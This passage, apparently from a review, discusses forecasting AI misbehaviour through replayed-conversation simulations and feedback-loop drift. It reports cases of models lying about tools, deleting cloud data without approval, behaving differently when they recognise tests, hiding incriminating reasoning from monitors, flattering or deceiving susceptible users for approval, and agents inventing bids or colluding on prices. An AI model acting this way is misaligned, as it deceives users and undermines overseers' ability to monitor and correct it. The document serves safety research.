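The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. A no-change forecast would have missed this rise, which a developer would very much want to know about before release. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it tripled instead, to 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

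The simulation did worst against the no-change forecast on fabricated facts, and without that one behaviour it would have beaten the forecast on average. The researchers had originally entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a mistake that favoured the simulation and gave a p-value of 0.20. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and reported the corrected, less favourable result.

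The no-change forecast was hard to beat partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects. The simulation came closer than that forecast to the real rate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the other 9. The result of 8 out of 11 somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen for having changed.

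The simulation had a lower penalty than the challenging prompts on 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecast after seeing the outcomes.

### Separating two kinds of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated surroundings differ from the live service, for example if a search tool returns different results. It can also go wrong because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each behaviour:

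- R is GPT-5.4's real rate after release.
- S is its rate when it replays its own real conversations.
- F is the forecast, its rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations.

S and R come from the same model and the same inputs, so a gap between them comes from the surroundings. F and S come from the same model in the same surroundings, so a gap between them comes from the inputs. The full error is the product of the two:

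F/R = (S/R) × (F/S)

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the model's rate on its own conversations is 10, and the forecast is 20. The surroundings cut the rate to a quarter of its real value and the old inputs then double it, so the forecast is half the real rate. A fairly good forecast can therefore contain two large errors that partly cancel.

The surroundings caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this. This is encouraging for the method, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will write.

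The 2.5-fold figure also gives some idea of how much inputs change between successive releases. GPT-5.2's conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, and GPT-5.4's from 12 to 26 March. Over that interval of about ten weeks, the change in inputs altered the rate of each tracked behaviour by at most a factor of 2.5.

It is unknown how much of that change the new model caused. Some of it may be outside drift, such as the end of the winter holidays, and some may be induced drift, if people learned what GPT-5.4 could do and asked for different things. The earlier replies in each conversation also came from a different model. To separate these influences, OpenAI would need a holdback group that still had GPT-5.2 during the same weeks in March. The comparison also covers only 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so it could miss people bringing entirely new subjects to a chatbot, or depending on it far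 more, if the rates of those misbehaviours stayed the same.

Rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes occurred between models. OpenAI adjusted its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in users' messages are not the only possible cause. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than their method of sampling conversations from a whole release.

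None of this measures drift over years. Suppose changes in users' inputs raise the rate of some behaviour by a factor of 1.2 at each of ten releases. Each forecast could miss this increase and still look good, because a factor of 1.2 is smaller than the method's typical error, but after ten releases the rate would be about six times as high. If the changes went in different directions, they would mostly cancel. Forecasts for one release at a time can't show which of these is happening, because each starts from the latest conversations, which already reflect all the earlier drift.

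Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a large jump in what models can do. The models they studied were closely related and had similar tools. If a new model could manage someone's email for a week, people would give it tasks that no earlier conversation contains.

### Replaying much older conversations

An experiment with older data gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls when the conversations are further out of date. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT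 conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Using inputs about two years old thus made the forecasts clearly worse but not useless. It is uncertain how much of the extra error comes from the inputs' age, because the people who wrote them also differed. Volunteers who know that their conversations will become public may avoid sensitive subjects. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adds that about two thirds of the conversations in its sample had at most two user messages, and that 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

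The errors also differ greatly between kinds of behaviour, which the averages don't show. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six behaviours that they consider most relevant to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), such as misrepresenting finished work and promising to keep working in the background. Raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others, though a few rates close to zero can inflate such a ratio. Old conversations seem to be least useful where the use of AI has changed most, which supports the warning about step changes.

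Because WildChat is public, anyone can replay it with any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 15 models from four laboratories, using 10,000 conversations and GPT-5.4 as a judge to look for any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations of several turns. The 11 models in both rankings came in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the two tests may agree only because both measure a model's general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They could not check the other companies' scores against real rates, because laboratories do not share their users' private conversations.

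### Coding agents and later releases

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, and the results depend on files and online services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be risky because it could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the results realistic, they gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past commands and results, and read-only access to online services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time without these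 aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The team had refined the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might be better at telling the two apart.

OpenAI has used the method for several releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported more confidence in the method and used it to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40 per cent more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07 per cent of replies instead of 0.05 per cent.

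Both rates came from simulations. If the simulator halves every model's rate of bad behaviour, the ratio between two models is still correct. The ratio is wrong if the simulator distorts one model's rate more than the other's, for example because only one model tends to misuse a tool that the simulator reproduces badly.

To check the simulator, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The typical error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the simulator so much since April that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. This is a loss, because comparing such forecasts with the outcome gives the strongest reason to trust them.

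The simulation of coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring found an increase of similar size when employees began to use the model, which gives the forecast some support.

The simulation gave the opposite result for the next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it is good news only if Astra would behave the same way outside a test.

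### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the testing company Apollo Research reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. A recognisable test can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* notes that one proposed remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use, and replayed conversations do so almost by definition.

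Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified these shares as tests:

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9% to 100%, depending on the evaluation |

The traditional evaluations were often recognisable as tests from their format, for example exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 0.08 per cent of simulated conversations and 0.12 per cent of real ones, compared with between 0.8 and 76 per cent in the traditional evaluations.

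In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations in ordinary chat. The later results for coding agents are less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the comparison is not exact, because several different models produced the original sessions. It considers the judge's choices more informative. The judge mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time.

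OpenAI also excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but the filter only removes cases where a model writes that awareness down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes evidence from the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its reasoning.

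The count of flags has a related weakness, because the monitor identified misbehaviour largely from the models' reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor could therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain some of the fall from 73 flags to 34. Checking the forecast after release with the same monitor would not reveal such a mistake.

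## Can simulation reveal drift in general-purpose AI systems?

Replayed conversations cannot show how people react to a new model, and those reactions can feed back into a general-purpose system in several ways. Users' ratings may shape the next version of a chatbot. Its answers may change what people believe and therefore what they write, its text may end up in later training data, and an agent that works for months relies on records it wrote itself. Researchers have mostly studied these feedback loops separately, in small closed-loop experiments. In several cases they deliberately built in the drift and then studied what makes it worse.

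### Learners that can change their own inputs

A model scored only on its predictions can improve by making people more predictable, as the biased coin showed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what leads a learner to do this. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for induced drift. Many learners never find this shortcut because they see only the immediate result of each prediction. The paper uses two tiny tests to find out which training changes remove this protection.

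In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. If the learner instead keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second number and zero for the first, its average error is about 1.25 on the second number and zero on the first. It therefore lowers its total error by making the first number easier to predict.

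In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a unit more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full unit more in the next one. The learner's objective includes only the current reward, so it should defect every time. If it cooperates, something in the training has made it optimize for later rounds.

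Simple learners passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which tunes learners' settings by training several learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then varying the settings at random. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that had been cooperating tended to have better rewards when they were compared, so their copies spread. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without this selection. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated as well, so the reward from its earlier cooperation appeared to come from its current choice.

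The researchers then built a toy news recommender. Its users grow more interested in whatever topic it puts at the top, and types of user who like the top article visit more often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately but also changed users' interests sooner, faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. When recommenders trained with and without this method were equally accurate, the extra drift appeared only if they were right more than 60 per cent of the time. A test on a weak model could therefore miss an effect that appears in a stronger one.

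Krueger and colleagues point out that drift is built into this simulation, so it isn't evidence that real news readers change in this way. Their finding is that the same measure of success led to different amounts of drift under different training methods. A chatbot company does something similar to population-based training if it tries several versions on real users and keeps the one with the best ratings. Even if the company trains each version only on short-run results, choosing among them by ratings can favour the version that has changed its users most.

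As a remedy, the team tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in the small tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

Choosing among versions of a system can also make it worse, even if it influences no one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, scores them on a set of test questions, and adopts the highest-scoring one if it seems to beat the current version. Suppose every proposed change really lowers accuracy by half a point, but in 60 per cent of rounds at least one looks like an improvement by luck. The system then loses an average of 0.3 points per round, or 15 points over 50 rounds, while its log lists about 30 improvements. Proposing more changes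 per round speeds up the decline, and using more test questions slows it. The result assumes fresh questions in every round. Developers commonly reuse the same ones, which changes the dynamics in a way this part of the theory does not describe.

### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can collect approval directly, as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, and train on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this loop. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated a cycle in which the model talks to simulated users, the users rate the conversations, and training makes well-rated replies more likely. Other language models played the users in four settings:

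- In therapy-like conversations, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and approve if the chatbot encourages them.
- Users ask for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails. They cannot see the failure, and they tend to disapprove if the chatbot mentions it.
- Users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
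- In political conversations, users approve of agreement.

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but within a few cycles it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

The researchers had decided what the users would reward, so a model trained to please them was bound to develop behaviour like this. The small amount of training needed is more surprising, since the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred honest advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their descriptions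 and encouraged only them.

Averages hide this kind of behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 80 per cent of conversations with 2 per cent of users and never with anyone else, its overall rate is 1.6 per cent. A benchmark that contains no such users would not detect the misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

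The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples to the training data, in some runs up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

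The experiment has an obvious gap as a forecast of long-run drift, because its feedback loop changes the model but not the simulated users. Conversations last one or two exchanges, and users carry no changed habits or beliefs from one conversation to the next. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant extra harm, but the training had become unstable, and they concluded that their method was too weak for the task. They did not test real users, partly because deploying such models would raise ethical problems.

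### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT model within days of releasing it. The model had been trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

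OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the release:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the fault.

OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to users' reactions than to experts' unease. The usual problem with A/B tests is that they end too soon, but the problem here was the measure. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the trial counted that approval among its results. A longer trial with the same measure might have looked just as good.

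The simulation and the incident agree on some points but not others:

| | Simulation | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Source of approval | Simulated users' ratings | Real users' ratings, alongside other signals |
| Behaviour | Lying, manipulation, extreme agreement | Flattery and validation |
| Targeting | Only susceptible users, in the 2 per cent version | None reported |
| Evidence of the cause | Controlled comparison | OpenAI's early assessment |
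| Cycles of feedback | Several | One update |

In both the simulation and the real case, the model became more agreeable after training on approval, and standard tests did not reveal the change. The evidence about the cause is weaker in the real case because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably added to the shift.

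The incident is also weak evidence about slow effects, because people noticed the fault within days. OpenAI could probably have found it with a set of prompts that invite flattery, without simulating a population of users, and the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. A simulation like that of Williams and colleagues could have helped earlier, by showing that a new reward signal based on ratings needed testing for sycophancy. But OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so another warning might have made no difference. If a model learned to flatter only a few susceptible users, a general sycophancy test could miss it, as the benchmarks did in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

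### Beliefs that pass between people and models

A chatbot may also influence people's opinions, learn from what they then write, and repeat those opinions back to them with apparent authority. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether this could entrench a false belief in a whole population. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes a new measurement every round. The language model combines the people's beliefs with trust λ₁, and each person then takes its answer into account with trust λ₂. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as equally reliable as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it.

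The people make one mistake. They treat the language model's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and in the next cycle they count it again. A unit of confidence that one person passes to the language model comes back to all N − 1 people, so after a full cycle it has become:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence from the echo grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. The random errors of the first few rounds then determine what everyone believes, and later evidence is too weak to correct them. In simulations with the product at 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.1, it converged on a false value in all 15 runs.

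With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, and with a million people, both need only exceed 0.001. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large population does not necessarily pass the threshold. As in performative prediction, the outcome depends on values that cannot be derived from the theory. The model also leaves out people who check facts for themselves and language models that learn from sources other than people's opinions.

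The researchers then replaced the equations with copies of GPT-4.1 Nano. A hundred copies each held an opinion on one of four controversial subjects from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert authority. It read all their opinions and announced a combined view, and the others revised theirs according to how much the researchers had instructed them to trust it. On all four subjects, opinions that had been spread out converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, the average rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9 over 200 rounds.

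The convergence follows fairly directly from the set-up, in which everyone listens to one trusted source, no new evidence arrives, and nobody talks to anyone else. The move to an extreme is harder to explain. If the authority had only averaged opinions that started around 0.5, the group would have settled near 0.5. Something in how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises or revises opinions must have pushed them away from the middle, and people might not do the same. Since one language model played every person, the simulated population may also have converged more easily than a real one would.

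Unlike most simulation studies, this one includes a comparison with real users. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI's researchers also replayed. They measured how varied the ideas related to morality, politics or religion were in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The service switched to a newer version of a model three times in the data, and each time the trend turned downwards on their main measure.

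Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the drops in variety were not just the result of different people joining. All six measures of variety dropped after new versions, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, so the support for the hypothesis is weak. Variety may also have dropped because a new version was better at certain tasks and attracted more questions about them. The hypothesis also requires that the new versions learned from people whom the old ones had influenced, which the data do not show. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary. A drop in the variety of subjects also does not show that people have settled on a false belief, since they can ask about fewer subjects without coming to agree on any of them.

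### Training on a model's own output

As text from language models spreads across the web, later models train on it. Shumailov and colleagues, among others, reported that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output get worse with each generation until they are useless, an effect known as model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) noted that most such studies assumed each generation's synthetic data replaced all earlier data. In reality, old web pages mostly stay available, and developers' training sets have grown. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion.

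The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write as many stories as the original set contained, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' errors increased every generation, and one model's eighth generation wrote non-words such as "lovedk". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. This pattern held for models of 9 million to 125 million parameters.

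Accumulating the data also kept errors roughly constant in models that generate the shapes of drug molecules. In models that generate faces, it slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Later generations of the face models still varied features such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

A simple mathematical case explains the difference. Suppose each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the next batch. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. If batches accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data, so it shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never exceeds about 1.64. In a third version, the new data replace the old but each batch is larger than the last, so generation i adds 1/i. The table gives the total in units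 of the first generation's error:

| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The third version rules out the simplest explanation, that accumulation works only because it provides more data. More data slows the growth of error, but the error still rises without limit unless the original data are kept. In an experiment with the language models, more data likewise slowed the decline but did not stop it.

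Among these experiments, this one gives a developer the most practical information, because the outcome depends on whether the developer keeps the old data rather than on an unknown fact about human psychology. However, the models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. The loop also contains no people who choose which outputs to publish or who change their own writing after reading them. Keeping the old data protects a model from losing what that data contained, but does not stop people from changing.

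### An agent that works from its own records

When an AI agent runs a business, its earlier decisions affect its later options. The stock it ordered last month determines what it can sell today, and the notes it wrote then are often all it can remember. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this by having a language model run a simulated vending machine business, in which it has to order stock, set prices and stay solvent. Each task is easy, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and other disruptions, and scores each model by its average final balance over five runs.

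Similar tests have multiplied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of an online store, a cross-border shop, a supermarket and a group of stores that share a warehouse. Most of them judge an agent mainly by how much money it makes. In August 2026, Andon Labs ran a competitive version of its Vending-Bench, in which Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of 11,182 dollars. Claude invented bids from rival suppliers during the test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the competing models began to coordinate prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

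In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested the idea in the real world by having a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees persuaded Claudius to give discounts, and after one jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. It announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. For two days it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

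Models struggled to stay consistent over long runs in both the simulation and the real shop, but many of the shop's losses came from customers who enjoyed outwitting it. Anthropic wrote in its second *Project Vend* report (2025) that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". Weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, when Claudius had newer models, better tools and a rule that it must research prices before quoting them. Customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts and tried other tricks, such as persuading the shop to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which is illegal in the United States.

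The second phase also produced a feedback loop that involved no customers. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another agent based on the same model. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night, each replying to the other's enthusiasm, until they were writing about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the manager did little for the business because it shared Claudius's blind spots. A simulation in which the same model plays both the agent and its surroundings could go wrong in the same way.

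It is hard to say how well the simulated scores predict real ones. Futurism contrasts the strong simulated result of Claude Opus 4.6 with a real trial of an earlier model in a newspaper's office, where an agent with 1,000 dollars bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. The difference could reflect progress between models as easily as a gap between simulation and reality. Andon Labs had real machines to compare with, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, with six different language models and more than 500 customers. A fair comparison would run the same models in the simulation and in matched real shops over the same months.

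At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs handed over to AI managers, an agent was misled by its own records. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the company's later work, Petersson (2026) describes how staff asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours. It concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, but the café had never been open outside them. A recommender makes the same mistake if it concludes that viewers dislike documentaries it has never shown them. The remedy in both cases is to try something the records don't cover, such as opening an hour earlier for a few weeks.

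### Why a general system is harder to simulate

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether simulation can work for systems with no fixed purpose. Sceptics point first to the difficulty of deciding what to include in the simulated user's state. For a video recommender, researchers can at least list plausible variables, such as interests and satisfaction, and Carroll and colleagues could represent preferences with one number per feature of the content. A general chatbot might change how well people write, whom they ask for advice, what they believe, or how often they check a fact. If researchers leave out the variable that matters, the simulation will look reassuring whatever else they include. In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, for example, the only thing that can change about each person is their opinion on one subject.

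The GPT-4o update only partly supports this objection. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk but did not measure it before release, so identifying more variables would not have helped.

The second objection, that people invent new uses after release, has better support. OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A simulator built from the previous year's conversations would have included few such users, though they may be the users a flattering model affects most. The designers of a simulated shop would also have been unlikely to think of tungsten cubes or onion contracts. But the weakness behind the cubes was general. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please. A simulated customer who haggled persistently over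 ordinary goods might have exposed that.

Other people and systems also adapt, as the shop's customers did when they moved from discounts to new tricks. A simulation can include some of this adaptation. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, each agent's prices depend on what its rivals do. But those rivals are current models, and a forecast for next year would need the models in use then. The tested system may not improve steadily either. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on the benchmark than its predecessor, apparently because Anthropic had dropped training meant to develop business skills.

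A model may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation. OpenAI's checks on replayed conversations found little sign of this in ordinary chat, but a simulated business is easier to recognise. Petersson describes a run in which Anthropic's model Fable considered refusing a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. The result is hard to interpret because the model might well treat a real customer better.

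Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, with its full history, and simulates only what happens next. The company used this method after a listener asked the AI manager of one of its radio stations for a song associated with Nazi marches, and the manager played it. To measure how often models would do this, the company copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 per cent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 trials each, the two models that never played it could still have a true rate of up to about 11 per cent.

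Simulations that start from a copied history are less suited to slow effects. Petersson reports that the copied history makes models much less likely to notice the simulation, especially during the first few turns. But forecasting drift takes many turns, and the real share of the history shrinks as the simulation runs. The customers after the copying point are also simulated, so a long run again depends on how well they imitate people.

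### Testing one loop at a time

Supporters of simulation can reply that a developer does not need to model everything, because several feedback loops are already known and a small experiment can test each one. For example, a study of model collapse examined a single loop and found that collapse depends on whether the original data is kept. A developer can act on that finding without knowing what people will use the next model for. Krueger and colleagues' tests likewise compare training methods without a realistic model of any user.

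This reply is weak because loops can interact. In the earlier example of a recommender that forecasts minutes of clips, the forecast settles if each extra minute of forecast adds 0.6 minutes of viewing. Suppose two loops each add 0.6 minutes, one through viewers' habits and one through creators who make more clips. Separate tests would find both loops stable, but together they add 1.2 minutes for each extra minute of forecast, so the forecast grows without limit.

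Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI says that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself and that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Krueger and colleagues' remedy also worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender, where both the audience and its interests could change. Testing loops in pairs would catch some of these cases with a manageable number of tests, since five loops make only ten pairs, but it would still miss a loop that nobody has thought of.

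The other argument in favour is that a bad result is a useful warning even if the simulation gets the size of the effect wrong. Williams and colleagues' simulation got the direction right before the GPT-4o incident, although the real model's behaviour was much milder than the simulated one's. But a simulation can raise a false alarm. A developer that took the early experiments on model collapse as a forecast might have given up on synthetic data altogether, even though the outcome depended on the assumption that old data is deleted, which few developers would do.

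A warning from a simulation therefore deserves more weight when the researchers did not build the result into the design. If simulated users reward encouragement, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, and this alone teaches a developer little. The chatbot also learned to single out 2 per cent of these users, and public benchmarks did not detect this. These findings are more informative because they follow less directly from the design. Qiu and colleagues' language-model experiment is weaker by this standard, because a population that trusts one source and receives no other evidence is almost certain to converge.

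A simulation that finds no harm shows that a system is safe from a feedback loop only if it could have revealed the problem, so good results deserve more suspicion than bad ones. Williams and colleagues found no extra harm when they trained over longer conversations, probably because their training method had failed, and a better method might have found the harm. Developers would do well to include a version of the system that they know to be harmful and check that the simulation detects it.

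All of these experiments also lack a measured rate at which people change. A year in Vending-Bench tests whether an agent stays competent, and the 200 rounds in Qiu and colleagues' simulation do not correspond to any number of weeks or months. To forecast how a chatbot will affect its users over a year, researchers would need to know how much people's beliefs or habits change after a given amount of use, just as the chocolate-and-kale forecast needed a weekly rate for satisfaction. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised trials and follow users for longer. Outside researchers could run a similar trial with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some volunteers but not others. Such a trial could estimate how much people trust what a chatbot tells them, which is the value (λ₂) that researchers currently have to assume in the belief model.
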